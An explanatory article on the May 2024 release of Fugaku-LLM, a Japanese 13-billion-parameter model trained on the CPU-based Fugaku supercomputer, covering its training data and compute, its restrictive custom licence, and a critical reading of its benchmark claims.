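# Fugaku-LLM: the May 2024 release, its licence, its benchmark scores and its reception

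## What was released in May 2024, and what data the model was trained on

Fugaku-LLM is a Japanese large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Seven Japanese universities, institutes and companies released it on 10 May 2024. It has about 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Roughly 60% of its training text is Japanese. Its makers trained it on Fugaku, a supercomputer in Kobe that has no GPUs, the graphics processors that almost everyone else uses to train such models.

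Fujitsu's *Release of “Fugaku-LLM”* (2024), the English version of the partners' joint announcement, reports that the model averaged 5.5 on a Japanese conversation test. It describes this as the best result among open models "trained using original data produced in Japan". The data condition matters because the fewer models meet it, the easier it is to rank first.

### The machine and the partners

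RIKEN, a national research institute, and Fujitsu developed Fugaku as the successor to a machine called K. *102 PFLOPS Lattice QCD quark solver on Fugaku* (2021), a physics paper, reports that Fugaku has 158,976 nodes (in effect separate computers wired together), each with 32 GiB of memory and one Fujitsu A64FX processor. Fugaku led the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers from June 2020 until Frontier, an American machine, overtook it in May 2022. By May 2024 it ranked fourth, according to The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024).

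The project began a year before the release. Fujitsu (2023) announced that four partners would start work on 24 May 2023, using the part of Fugaku's capacity that serves government policy. Three more partners joined on 15 August. Rio Yokota, a professor at Tokyo Institute of Technology, led the team.

| Partner | Joined | Part in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Institute of Technology | May 2023 | Led the project; divided the training among nodes and sped up their communication |
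| Tohoku University | May 2023 | Collected training data and selected the type of model |
| Fujitsu | May 2023 | Sped up computation and communication; carried out the training and the later fine-tuning |
| RIKEN | May 2023 | Supplied the machine; worked on parallel training and communication |
| CyberAgent, an internet company | August 2023 | Supplied training data |
| Nagoya University | August 2023 | Studied uses of the model in AI that generates 3D shapes |
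| Kotoba Technologies, a start-up | August 2023 | Moved the deep-learning software to Fugaku |

Five of the seven partners worked on making Fugaku train faster, worked on getting the software to run there, or supplied the training data. The model itself was formally a by-product. *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」政策対応枠における大規模言語モデル分散並列学習手法の開発について*, a set of slides the partners prepared in 2023 for MEXT, Japan's education and science ministry, gives the purpose as developing a method for distributed training. The partners promised to publish the models that came out of the test runs. This may be why the public documents give much more detail about speed than about data.

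The main difficulty was speed, because training is mostly multiplication of large matrices, which CPUs do slowly. The slides list the A64FX at 13.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against a best-case 1,979 trillion for Nvidia's H100 GPU. But GPUs were scarce, and Japan already had Fugaku. The team adapted Megatron-DeepSpeed, a training program that combines software from Nvidia and Microsoft, and raised its efficiency from 10% of the processors' theoretical peak in May 2023 to 25% in September. By the release, the partners reported matrix multiplication 6 times faster and communication between nodes 3 times faster, though training as a whole may not have sped up by either factor. To speed up communication, Nakamura, Saji and colleagues changed the step in which all nodes pool their partial results, so that each node exchanges data only with its direct neighbours in the network (*富岳上の大規模機械学習におけるAll-reduce通信の高速化*,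 2024). The final run used 13,824 nodes, or 8.7% of the machine.

The partners chose 13 billion parameters as a compromise. More parameters generally make a model better but require more computing power to run, and the partners judged 13 billion manageable on the computers of 2024. They compared this with the 7 billion common among Japanese models of 2023. Others in Japan had also reached 13 billion. RIKEN (2023) mentions Stockmark-13b, from the company Stockmark, in November of that year, and LLM-jp, a research collaboration around Japan's National Institute of Informatics, released a model of that size too.

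### What the partners published

The main release consists of two models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The base model has only learned to continue a text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. The team trained it further on examples of requests and good answers to produce the instruction-tuned model, which responds to what a user wants. The instruction-tuned model scored the 5.5 average.

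The project's Fugaku-LLM account also has a version of the instruction-tuned model in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. The training code is on GitHub as DeepSpeedFugaku. Fujitsu also offered the model through its Research Portal, where visitors could try the company's technologies for free. A custom licence permits commercial use.

The code matters even though few people have a Fugaku to run it on. It is the direct product of the project's stated purpose, and other engineers can study it to see how the team adapted the training to the machine.

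### How much text, and how much computing

Fujitsu's English announcement gives the size of the training data as 380 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the Japanese announcement, Tokyo Tech's *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」で学習した大規模言語モデル「Fugaku-LLM」を公開* (2024), gives "about 400 billion". The difference is most likely due to rounding. Both put the Japanese share at about 60%, with English, mathematics and program code making up the rest.

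Sixty per cent of 380 billion is 228 billion Japanese tokens, which leaves 152 billion for everything else. With the rounder total of 400 billion, the Japanese part comes to 240 billion. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (Saito, Mizuki and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 35 models, lists Fugaku-LLM with 200 billion Japanese and 200 billion English tokens. The paper assumes that half the text was Japanese when no exact number was found for a Japanese model trained from scratch, and it apparently does so here. The error is odd, since Yokota co-wrote the paper. The 60% in the announcements is more reliable.

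Fugaku-LLM was trained on 380 billion tokens, or about 29 for each of its 13 billion parameters. Llama 2 13B, a model of the same size from the American company Meta, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to Saito and colleagues, or about 150 per parameter. CyberAgent itself had trained a smaller model, CyberAgentLM2-7B, on 1.3 trillion tokens, so a shortage of text probably did not hold Fugaku-LLM to 380 billion. Machine time seems the likelier limit, though the partners don't discuss it.

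These comparisons are also rough because the same text can produce different token counts for different models. Each model has a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens, and a tokenizer with few Japanese entries in its vocabulary will split the same Japanese sentence into more tokens.

The cost of training follows from the two numbers already given. Saito and colleagues use the standard approximation

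C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. To predict a token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For Fugaku-LLM this gives 6 × 13 billion × 380 billion, or about 3 × 10²² operations, and taking 400 billion tokens instead hardly changes the result. In the ministry slides the partners put GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, at 3 × 10²³, ten times as much.

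At the September 2023 efficiency of 25% of the processors' 32-bit peak, the run would have taken an estimated two weeks or slightly more on 13,824 nodes. At the project's initial 10%, it would have taken more than five weeks. Those nodes together have about the same theoretical peak speed as 300 Nvidia A100 GPUs, a modest cluster. *LLM-jp* (2024) describes a cluster of 128 A100s, on which that collaboration trained the second version of its 13-billion-parameter model with about two thirds of Fugaku-LLM's computation.

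The formula also shows a mistake in The Next Platform's extrapolation to the whole of Fugaku. The publication reasoned that, if 8.7% of the machine could train this model, all of it could perhaps train one with 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. Both figures are about 11.5 times the originals, and computation grows with their product, so the run would need about 130 times the computation on only 11.5 times as many nodes. It would take more than eleven times as long as the original run, or close to half a year.

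### What "domestic" can mean

Developers can make a model good at Japanese by training it from scratch, starting from random parameters, or by continual pre-training. Continual pre-training takes an existing model, usually one trained mostly on English, and trains it further on Japanese text. Swallow 13B is a typical example. Its developers, who included Yokota, trained Llama 2 13B on about 100 billion more tokens. Swallow was trained on less than half as much Japanese as Fugaku-LLM, but it also had the benefit of Llama 2's original training on 2 trillion tokens, which Meta had paid for.

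Most Japanese developers chose continual pre-training, and the partners present Fugaku-LLM as the domestic alternative. "Domestic" covers several claims here, some better supported than others.

According to the documents, about 60% of the training tokens are Japanese-language text. This is the plainest sense in which the model's data is Japanese.

*Text collected in Japan.* CyberAgent collected the Japanese part, so the documents support this sense for the same 60%. This is a weaker claim than saying the text was produced in Japan, because Japanese companies commonly gather Japanese text from foreign archives. For example, slides from the National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2024) list Common Crawl, an American archive of web pages, among the sources of LLM-jp's Japanese corpora. CyberAgent's sources are not public, so it is unknown how much of its text came from foreign archives.

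The documents describe the other 40% only as English, mathematics and code, without giving its origin. NII's slides point developers to two ready-made English collections, the Pile and Dolma, both assembled by American groups. The team may have used similar collections as a sensible way to save effort, but this is a guess based on common practice.

There is good evidence that Fugaku-LLM was trained from scratch rather than built on a foreign model. On the model card, the page that describes the model on Hugging Face, the Fugaku-LLM team calls it a domestic model "pre-trained from scratch". The card gives the model type as GPT-2, the name of a 2019 OpenAI model, but here the name refers to the architecture, the arrangement of the network's layers. The team trained its own parameters. The Next Platform's account is confusing on this point because it describes Megatron as a model that Nvidia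 had trained and that the team then chose. The team took training software from Nvidia, not a trained model. Fugaku-LLM's learned parameters are therefore domestic, although its design and much of its software are foreign, as they are for practically every Japanese model.

The documents also support the claim that the hardware is Japanese. Fujitsu developed the A64FX processor, although it uses an instruction set from the British company Arm. The partners emphasize the Japanese hardware and connect it with economic security and the future of Japan's semiconductor technology. The hardware's origin has no bearing on whether the data is original or Japanese.

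The English announcement words its headline claim in two ways. In the summary, the partners compare Fugaku-LLM with open models trained on original data produced in Japan, so "produced in Japan" describes the data. Further down, they compare it with open models "produced in Japan and trained with original data", where the phrase describes the models. The Japanese wording allows both readings. "Original" is also ambiguous. The Japanese word is *dokuji*, roughly "one's own", which is translated elsewhere in the English text as "proprietary" and "the team's own".

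If the claim means that all the data came from Japan, nothing in the documents supports it for the 152 billion tokens of English, mathematics and code. If it means that the model is Japanese, was not built on a foreign model, and was trained on data the team selected, it holds up reasonably well. The second reading is more charitable and probably what the partners meant, but it makes the claim less impressive than it sounds in the summary.

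### Whether training from scratch makes the model transparent

The partners argue that the model is superior in transparency and safety because they trained it from scratch on their own data, so "the entire learning process can be understood".

Fugaku-LLM's developers can search all of its training data for the source if the model repeats a slander or a private address. A team that builds on Llama 2 doesn't know exactly what Meta trained it on, so it can search only the Japanese text it added.

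Outsiders can download the parameters, read the training code and inspect the tokenizer, but the corpus has not been published, and the partners call the Japanese part of it proprietary. The corpus is not properly described either. The model card's section on training datasets has an entry for instruction tuning but none for the pre-training text, from which the model acquired nearly all it knows. The public has only the corpus's total size, the approximate Japanese share, the name of the company that collected the Japanese text and a list of the other ingredients. This is not enough to check whether the corpus contains a particular book, or the questions of a benchmark on which the model later did well. The people who know which texts shaped Fugaku-LLM are in Japan, but outsiders can learn hardly more about those texts than about the ones used for Llama 2.

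When the project started, Kentaro Inui of Tohoku University described its aim in Fujitsu's announcement as an open-source model, based mainly on Japanese data, "with transparency in its training data". Inui expected that researchers who could trace the data would be able to study bias, misinformation and hallucination, the tendency of such models to make things up, in a scientifically sound way. Such research requires access to the text. CyberAgent, which supplied the Japanese data, joined three months later. Its ownership of that data may be why the plan changed, though the partners do not explain the change.

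The LLM-jp collaboration had shown that training data could be published. Anyone can obtain the first version of its corpus, which holds about 137.5 billion Japanese tokens from Wikipedia and a public collection of web pages. LLM-jp's *Details of the fine-tuned v1.1 model* (2024) also names five datasets used for instruction tuning and gives the number of examples in each, such as 15,011 in English from databricks-dolly-15k and as many in a Japanese version. Outsiders can read these examples to see what the model learned to imitate.

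Fugaku-LLM takes its tokenizer from this more open project. It uses version 2.2 of the LLM-jp tokenizer, in a variant whose name indicates 10,000 entries for code, 20,000 for English and 30,000 for Japanese. Fugaku-LLM can still claim to be a domestic model, since LLM-jp is also Japanese, but "the team's own" doesn't describe every component. Because LLM-jp publishes the tokenizer, outsiders can find out exactly how the team split its text into tokens, but not what the text was.

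The safety argument is weaker. Developers who know their training data can remove harmful material from it, but the partners describe no such filtering in either announcement and report no safety tests. Nor is Japanese text inherently safer than English text. Saito and colleagues warn that models built for one language are likely to absorb the social biases of that language's speakers. The Fugaku-LLM team gives the usual warning on the model card that the output may contain falsehoods, biases and content that infringes on other people's rights.

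## What the licence allows and forbids

Fugaku-LLM's licence is its Terms of Use, ten articles that Tokyo Tech and its six partners issued for this model alone. Users must accept the terms and share their contact details on Hugging Face before downloading the files, but they don't need individual approval. The terms also include the model card's warning about falsehoods and biases. The warning has legal force there, and users who accept the terms agree to bear the consequences of false or biased output.

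### The terms, article by article

Article 1 allows users to run the model for commercial or non-commercial purposes, modify it, copy it, distribute it, and build services on it or on a modified version. They must include the Terms of Use in the licence of any copy they distribute and in the terms of any service they offer. Anyone who distributes a modified version must also declare the change. Users who break the terms lose the right to use the model, and the article does not provide for a warning or grace period.

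One third party who converted Fugaku-LLM to the GGUF format, for example, met these duties with a page that links to the original terms and warns users that they accept them by using the file. The Japanese text requires the new licence to "include" the terms, so on a strict reading a link might not be enough and the full text might be needed. People who pass the model on don't have to collect contact details, so the partners can't know everyone who has it.

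Under Article 2, the partners give no warranty and accept no liability. A user must compensate them for any damage that results from the user's activity, even if the user was not at fault and broke none of the terms. The user must also handle disputes with third parties at their own expense.

Article 3 lists what users may not do with the model:

- infringe intellectual property, or risk doing so
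- infringe property, privacy or portrait rights, or risk doing so
- discriminate against, insult or defame anyone
- practise law without authorization, or provide legal advice from anyone but a qualified professional
- provide financial advice from anyone but a qualified professional
- perform medical acts, including giving health advice and suggesting treatments
- do anything else that requires a permit by law

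Read literally, the last item would bar a licensed insurer from using the model in its licensed business. The partners more likely meant to bar only activities for which the user lacks the required permit. Article 6 supports this reading because it requires users to obtain any export permits they need under Japanese or American law. That requirement would be pointless if the terms banned every activity that needs a permit.

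The partners claim no rights in the output (Article 5), and users own any new rights that arise when they modify the model. But Article 4 extends the bans to the output. Users must also check the output for accuracy, legality and ethical soundness.

Japanese law governs the terms, and the Tokyo District Court has exclusive jurisdiction in the first instance. Only the Japanese text is binding, and it differs from the English translation in at least one respect. Both versions require users to pay compensation, but the English says users must "indemnify, defend and hold harmless" the partners, while the Japanese has only a vaguer promise to cause them no trouble. The binding text therefore doesn't include a duty to defend, which usually means taking on the other side's legal defence during the case.

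### Four cases

The Terms of Use allow a firm to fine-tune Fugaku-LLM on its product manuals, sell the result as a customer-service chatbot and keep the modified parameters to itself. If the firm offers only the service, it doesn't have to declare the modification, because that duty applies to redistribution. But its own terms of service must include the Terms of Use. Every customer would then apparently accept the bans in Article 3, and perhaps also the duty to compensate Fujitsu and six other institutions. Some business customers would surely refuse. It is unclear whether someone who only types questions into the chatbot counts as a user of Fugaku-LLM.

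A clinic that builds a symptom checker on the model would break the licence's terms. The checker gives health advice, and the medical ban has no exception for professionals, so it isn't clear that having a doctor review each answer would make the checker permissible. The clinic could still use the model to book appointments. It is less clear whether the clinic could use it to summarize a patient's notes for a doctor, since a summary isn't advice but is part of the treatment.

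Lawyers have more freedom under the licence. A lawyer who drafts an opinion with the model, checks it and signs it is presumably complying. It is unclear whether a law firm may offer a chatbot that answers clients directly, because the licence doesn't specify whether such advice comes from the firm or from the model.

A developer might instead generate a million Japanese dialogues with Fugaku-LLM and train another model on them. No article forbids this, and the partners claim no rights in the dialogues. Article 1 defines a modified work as a language model made by modifying Fugaku-LLM. If the new model has its own parameters and takes only training data from Fugaku-LLM, it doesn't seem to fit this definition and probably needn't carry the Terms of Use. The bans still cover what the developer does with the dialogues, though it is unclear whether training a medical chatbot on them counts as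 a medical use. If the developer publishes the dialogues, people who download them haven't agreed to the terms, so the partners would have little to enforce against them.

A blogger who publishes a passage from the model has a duty to check it. If the passage falsely accuses a named person of fraud and that person sues, the blogger must pay for the defence and can't recover the loss from the partners. If the person also sues Fujitsu, Fujitsu can seek compensation from the blogger. These terms apply even if the falsehood came from the training text, which the blogger can't inspect.

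This protection does not stop the accused person, who never agreed to the terms, from suing the partners. Japan's Consumer Contract Act also voids clauses that free a business from all liability to a consumer, so a court might not apply Article 2 in full against a private individual.

### Open-weight but not open-source

Fugaku-LLM is an open-weight model, meaning that people can download its parameters, or weights. "Open-source" is a stricter term. The usual standard for software is the Open Source Definition, ten criteria that the Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, has maintained since 1998. The sixth bars licences from restricting a program's use in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. The medical ban plainly violates this criterion. Much of the rest of the licence would be acceptable, since ordinary open-source licences also disclaim warranties and often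 require people to pass on the terms and mark their changes, but the duty to compensate the developers is unusual.

In October 2024, five months after the release, the Initiative published a separate definition for AI. Under it, developers of an open-source AI system must let people use the system for any purpose without asking permission. They must also provide the parameters, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They may withhold data that they cannot share, but must still describe where it came from and how they selected and processed it. CyberAgent's ownership of the Japanese text might therefore not have ruled out Fugaku-LLM by itself, but the model fails the definition because this description is missing and because of the bans in Article 3.

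In the 2024 announcement, Fujitsu and its partners call the model "open" but never "open source", although an open-source model had been the aim in 2023. Their headline claim is that Fugaku-LLM ranks first among "open" models. "Open" has to mean open-weight here, because Fugaku-LLM is not open-source. The comparison therefore covers all models that have downloadable parameters and meet the data condition, whatever their licences.

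### Whether the restrictions are a good idea

BigScience, the international research project behind the language model BLOOM, has a similar licence, the Responsible AI License (RAIL). According to SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide*, it allows commercial use, prohibits illegal, discriminatory or harmful uses, and requires the same restrictions on derivative models.

The argument for such terms is that developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a licence is one of their few remaining means of control. The partners reported no safety tests for Fugaku-LLM, and a wrong diagnosis would hurt patients who never saw the terms. Universities and a national research institute might also have refused to give the model away if they had to answer for every use of it.

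However, much of what Article 3 forbids is already illegal in Japan, including defamation and unlicensed legal practice, so the article mostly makes existing offences a breach of contract as well. People who mean harm will ignore it, and the partners can't see what happens on a private computer. The burden falls on careful users, who may need a lawyer to find out whether their project counts as health advice. A developer who merges several models with custom licences also has to satisfy all of their terms at once.

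The ban on medical advice has no exception for qualified professionals, though the partners wrote one into the clauses on legal and financial advice. A ban with that exception would still have addressed most of the reasonable worry about medical advice. Without it, the ban applies equally to a quack and to a hospital that would test the model carefully, and the hospital is much more likely to obey.

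### The Apache 2.0 misreport

Readers of The Decoder's *Fugaku-LLM is an open source language model optimized for Japanese* would not have learned of these restrictions. The AI news site reported that people could use the models and source code for research and business if they complied with the Apache 2.0 licence. That standard open-source licence permits any use, provided that people who redistribute the material keep the notices and mark changed files. A clinic relying on the article would have thought its symptom checker was allowed.

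The Decoder was wrong to say that Fugaku-LLM is under Apache 2.0. The licence file that accompanies the model contains the Terms of Use, and a list of Japanese models on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, gives the same licence. The mistake doesn't come from the announcements, in which Fujitsu and Tokyo Tech require users to comply with the licence but don't name it. Shilov, in *Fujitsu uses Fugaku supercomputer to train LLM*, mentioned only "specified licensing terms". The Decoder also said Apache 2.0 covered the Fujitsu Research Portal, where Fujitsu (2024) required visitors to register and accept another set of terms.

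The code's origins may explain this. The partners adapted it from Megatron-DeepSpeed, which descends from Nvidia's Megatron-LM, according to the page for another adaptation, BigScience's *Megatron-DeepSpeed* (2021). Nvidia put most of Megatron-LM under its own permissive terms, but Megatron-LM's licence file also contains the Apache licence, for code from Hugging Face and Google, and the MIT licence, a very short permissive one, for code from Facebook.

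Such a mixture is easy to mislabel. A copy on a server at Paris-Saclay University, *Megatron-DeepSpeed* (2021), is labelled "Apache License 2.0", while ecosyste.ms lists the licence of BigScience's version as "other". DeepSpeedFugaku belongs to the same family, so a journalist may have seen the Apache licence there and assumed that it covered the whole release. This is a guess, and even if it is right, Apache 2.0 probably covers only some of the code, and it doesn't apply to the model's parameters.

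### Llama 3 and LLM-jp

The Terms of Use were not unusually strict for their time. On 18 April 2024, three weeks before the Fugaku-LLM release, Meta had published Llama 3 under a custom licence. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and others had to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". Meta also forbade users to improve other language models with Llama 3's output, a ban it relaxed with Llama 3.1 that July. Meta was more lenient on medicine, prohibiting only unauthorized or unlicensed practice.

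The National Institute of Informatics now uses Apache 2.0 for its newest LLM-jp models. The table applies the three licences to the four cases.

| Case | Fugaku-LLM | Llama 3 | LLM-jp-4.1 (Apache 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a fine-tuned chatbot | Yes, with the Terms of Use in the service's own terms | Yes, below 700 million monthly users and with the notice | Yes |
| A clinic's symptom checker | No | Apparently yes, if licensed professionals run it | Yes |
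| Training another model on the output | Yes, subject to the bans in Article 3 | Only Llama 3 and models derived from it | Yes |
| Covering the developers' losses when a third party sues | Yes | Yes | Only if the user has promised others a warranty or taken on extra liability |

Japanese developers could already use permissive licences in May 2024. LLM-jp's volunteer-maintained list of Japanese models shows the collaboration's own 13-billion-parameter models under Apache 2.0. The collaboration did not release all its models this way. The National Institute of Informatics' *LLM-jp-3 172B Terms of Use* required people to apply for a later, much larger model and obtain individual permission, which is stricter than any condition in Fugaku-LLM's terms. The opening of the institute's terms matches that of Fugaku-LLM's almost word for word, so the institute may have used Fugaku-LLM's terms as a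 template.

The return to Apache 2.0 came with more data. The National Institute of Informatics' *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026) announced the release of three models on 28 September 2026, along with the data from their post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. The data consists of fine-tuning examples and data for preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Fugaku-LLM's data is more open for this stage than for pre-training. The list on ecosyste.ms gives three public datasets for its instruction tuning, OASST1, Dolly and GSM8K. Outsiders can therefore read those examples, though not necessarily in the form the team used.

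## What the benchmark scores show

The partners' claim to first place depends on one test, Japanese MT-Bench, which they ran themselves.

### How the test works

The American research group LMSYS built MT-Bench to measure how well a model follows instructions over a conversation. According to Sugimoto's survey of the field as of April 2024, *Exploring Open Large Language Models for the Japanese Language*, the British company Stability AI made the Japanese version and adapted some questions to Japanese culture. The test has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories. In one writing question, the model has to write a guide to business email for new employees, including the correct use of honorifics, and then criticize its own guide (Kamata 2024, *W&B webinar LLM leaderboard Neo*).

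Such requests have no single right answer, so another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, grades each reply from 1 to 10. *大規模言語モデルを評価するためのベストプラクティス* (Kamata, Yamamoto and Shibata, 2024), a white paper from the company Weights & Biases, describes how three models answered one of the reasoning questions. They had to explain why Tanaka, who is very healthy, has to go to the hospital every day. Google's Gemini Pro replied that a healthy person wouldn't need to go, Anthropic's Claude 2 said it didn't have enough information, and GPT-4 suggested that Tanaka might work there.

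The partners followed the procedure of Nejumi Leaderboard Neo, Weights & Biases' public ranking of models' Japanese ability. The ranking combined Japanese MT-Bench, which tests conversation, with llm-jp-eval, a collection of tests with short, checkable answers. The partners published a score only for Japanese MT-Bench. In Kamata's sample settings, the model gives one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per turn, with little randomness.

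Tokyo Tech and its partners report two changes to the code. They stopped the tokenizer from adding its special markers to the prompt, which is probably harmless, since a stray end-of-text marker can make a model stop before it has answered. They also capped answers at just under 2,048 tokens. If the leaderboard limited other models to 1,024, Fugaku-LLM could give longer answers, though this would matter only for answers that exceeded the lower limit.

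### Eight scores and their average

| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Humanities and social sciences | 9.18 |
| Roleplay | 8.20 |
| STEM (science and technology) | 7.25 |
| Writing | 7.25 |
| Extraction (finding facts in a given text) | 4.10 |
| Reasoning | 3.40 |
| Mathematics | 2.30 |
| Coding | 2.10 |

The eight scores add up to 43.78. Divided by eight, that gives 5.47, which the partners rounded to 5.5 in the announcements.

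The model's scores vary widely by category, though. The top four categories have a mean of 7.97 and the bottom four a mean of 2.98, on a scale where the lowest possible grade is 1. Without the humanities, the overall average would be 4.94. Fujitsu's announcement gives only the 5.5 average and the 9.18 for the humanities, so its readers would not learn that the model can barely program.

The model did better in the four categories that mostly require fluent prose about a topic than in those where answers are mostly either right or wrong. The low mathematics score is a little surprising because the team included mathematics in the pre-training data and used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, for instruction tuning.

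GPT-4 may also have graded the essays generously. Kamata, Yamamoto and Shibata warn that language models used as graders tend to favour long answers and may praise an answer as specific and detailed when its content is false. The 9.18 is therefore good evidence that the model writes convincing Japanese about history or economics, but weaker evidence that what it writes is true.

The humanities score also comes from only 20 grades, one for each of two turns in ten questions. If a single answer had received a 1 instead of a 9, the score would have dropped by 0.4, to 8.78, and the overall average by 0.05. A difference of a few tenths between two models in one category therefore means little.

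After reporting the model's 9.18 in the humanities category, Fujitsu says it expects the model to be able to hold natural conversations using *keigo*, Japanese honorific speech. But that category tests knowledge. The roleplay and writing categories are closer to what the partners had in mind, and the model's scores there are respectable but lower, at 8.20 and 7.25.

### Why scores from different leaderboards don't compare

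Fugaku-LLM's Japanese MT-Bench score can't be used to rank it against models scored elsewhere, because the scores depend on the grader. The Swallow Project, the group behind the Swallow models, runs its own evaluations and reports lower scores than other leaderboards for the same models. It attributes the gap to the version of GPT-4 used as the grader, since many leaderboards use the one from June 2023 and the project uses one from November 2023. It found that the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

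Two models' Japanese MT-Bench scores are comparable only if the same version of the grader produced both, because a model with a 5.0 from a stricter version might well be better than one with a 5.5 from a more lenient version. The Swallow Project could have provided such a comparison for Fugaku-LLM, but it lists only the base model and runs Japanese MT-Bench only on instruction-tuned models. It also converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

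### Highest among which models?

The partners named no runner-up and published no scores for rival models beside their own, so the announcements alone aren't enough to check the claim that Fugaku-LLM was the best open model trained on original Japanese data. Kamata, Yamamoto and Shibata advise some caution about developers' self-reported results. Developers choose the test conditions and the models to compare with, and may unintentionally favour their own model.

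The size of the field is easier to establish. Sugimoto lists 18 selected Japanese base models available at the end of April 2024. Developers had trained only six of them from scratch:

- LLM-jp-13B
- PLaMo-13B, from the company Preferred Networks
- Stockmark-13B
- Weblab-10B, from a laboratory at the University of Tokyo
- Japanese StableLM Alpha 7B, from Stability AI
- CyberAgentLM2-7B, often called CALM2

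The other twelve were made by further training a foreign model, so they don't meet the data condition. They include every model on the list with more than 13 billion parameters. The remaining six date from August to November 2023, at least half a year before Fugaku-LLM came out.

A strict reading of "original data produced in Japan" would exclude some of these six as well. According to LLM-jp's list of Japanese models, LLM-jp-13B and PLaMo-13B were trained largely on public collections, including the Pile and Google's multilingual web corpus mC4. Stockmark-13B was also trained on mC4, as well as Japanese patents and the company's own web corpus. A strict reading might also exclude Fugaku-LLM, because the origin of its English text and code is unknown.

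Fugaku-LLM was probably better than these six models, at least in conversation. On a chart of the Nejumi results, Kamata, Yamamoto and Shibata place LLM-jp-13B among the models that did better on short questions than in conversation. Its developers had tuned it on training data from the same collection as the short questions, so its advantage on them may not carry over to other tasks. CyberAgentLM2-7B has about half as many parameters as Fugaku-LLM. PLaMo-13B is the model most likely to be an exception, because it has as many parameters as Fugaku-LLM and was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, about four times as many.

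The claim looks much weaker without the data condition. *Evaling llm-jp-eval (evals are hard)*, a blog post from the developer Shisa.AI, identifies Qarasu-14B as the top Japanese open model on Nejumi's Japanese MT-Bench ranking. Qarasu is about the same size as Fugaku-LLM but derives from Qwen, a Chinese model. If Fugaku-LLM had beaten it, the partners could have called their model the best Japanese open model without the data condition. They kept the condition, which suggests that they couldn't. However, Qarasu scored only 0.14 out of 1 on llm-jp-eval, partly because it answered in Japanese where the test expected an English label.

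Other comparisons also favour continual pre-training, though none of them includes Fugaku-LLM:

- *A repo for evaluating Japanese LLMs* gives means over four Japanese tests. ELYZA's 13-billion-parameter model, built on Llama 2, has 5.26, and CyberAgentLM2-7B has 4.76. The ELYZA model is also nearly twice as large.
- When the Swallow Project introduced its first models, it compared the 13-billion-parameter one with Japanese models of that size trained from scratch, as no other continually pre-trained model of that size was out. Swallow did better.

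The qualifier "open" also matters. Kamata, Yamamoto and Shibata found that only closed commercial models did well on both halves of the Nejumi leaderboard in spring 2024. The versions of GPT-4 were far ahead, and Gemini Pro and Claude 2 were about level with GPT-3.5. Sugimoto also notes that Japanese models scored below GPT-4.

Even with its qualifiers, the claim held for only about two months. CyberAgent, which had supplied Fugaku-LLM's Japanese data, released CyberAgentLM3-22B-chat on 9 July 2024, according to the Swallow Project's *Swallow LLM Leaderboard*. CyberAgent had also trained this model from scratch. It later scored about 7 on Japanese MT-Bench in an evaluation where GPT-4 scored about 7.5. That evaluation may have used a different grader, but the model's lead of about a point and a half over Fugaku-LLM is probably too large for that to explain. With 22 billion parameters, it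 also needs more computing power to run than Fugaku-LLM.

### What 35 models show about Japanese training

Saito and colleagues looked more directly at whether training from scratch on Japanese text was a good idea, which a single conversation test can't show. They gave 19 tests, ten in Japanese and nine in English, to 35 base models, including Fugaku-LLM. They left out instruction-tuned models to see what the pre-training had achieved. Their results therefore concern a different model from the one that scored 5.47.

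Models that did well on an English test of school and university subjects also did well on its Japanese translation, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean a perfect match. The correlation was 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.98 for programming. Developers can apparently teach a model to do arithmetic in Japanese by training it in English.

Scores on questions about Japan and on translation from English into Japanese, however, had little relation to scores on other tasks. One of the tests of knowledge about Japan even correlated negatively with most of the English tests.

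The team then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that reduces many scores to a few underlying factors. One factor, a general ability that affects nearly all the tests, accounted for 65% of the variation between models. A factor for Japanese knowledge and translation into Japanese accounted for another 15%.

Finally, they compared these factors with the training compute spent on each language. They multiplied a model's parameters by its training tokens in that language and took the logarithm, so that each tenfold increase counts as an equal step. They found these correlations:

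| Ability | With English compute | With Japanese compute |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 0.916 | Weak |
| Japanese knowledge and translation into Japanese | 0.164 | 0.779 |

This is the best argument for projects like Fugaku-LLM. Models seem to need Japanese text to learn about Japan, and English text is a poor substitute. It isn't proof, because correlations don't establish causes and the models aren't independent, with many derived from Llama 2. But the team found similar factors and correlations when they kept only the 20 models trained from scratch.

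The paper's low estimate of Fugaku-LLM's Japanese text hardly affects the result. Using the announced share would raise the model's Japanese compute by 14%, which is a small change on a logarithmic scale, and the model is one of 25.

Fugaku-LLM was trained on more Japanese text than Swallow 13B but far less of everything else. From the findings above, one would expect it to know a lot about Japan for its size and to be weak at most other things, particularly arithmetic and programming. The conversation scores look broadly consistent with this, although the humanities questions aren't specifically about Japan.

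Five of the Japanese models were trained from scratch: Fugaku-LLM, LLM-jp-13B v2.0, CyberAgentLM2-7B and two versions of SB Intuitions' Sarashina2. Saito and colleagues call these models' scores competitive on most of the Japanese tests, except arithmetic and programming. In the appendix, however, they describe the group as consistently behind the continually pre-trained models. The team had already called the performance of models trained mainly on Japanese relatively low in slides from August 2024, *LLMに日本語テキストを学習させる意義*.

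They suggest that this is because the models are small and had limited training budgets. This is plausible, since none of the five has more than 13 billion parameters, while four of the 15 continually pre-trained models have 70 billion. The comparison is therefore partly between small and large models, and it doesn't show that training from scratch is worse on the same training budget. Yokota, the leader of the Fugaku-LLM project, is a co-author of the paper that reports this unflattering result. Each model's scores are in a public dataset.

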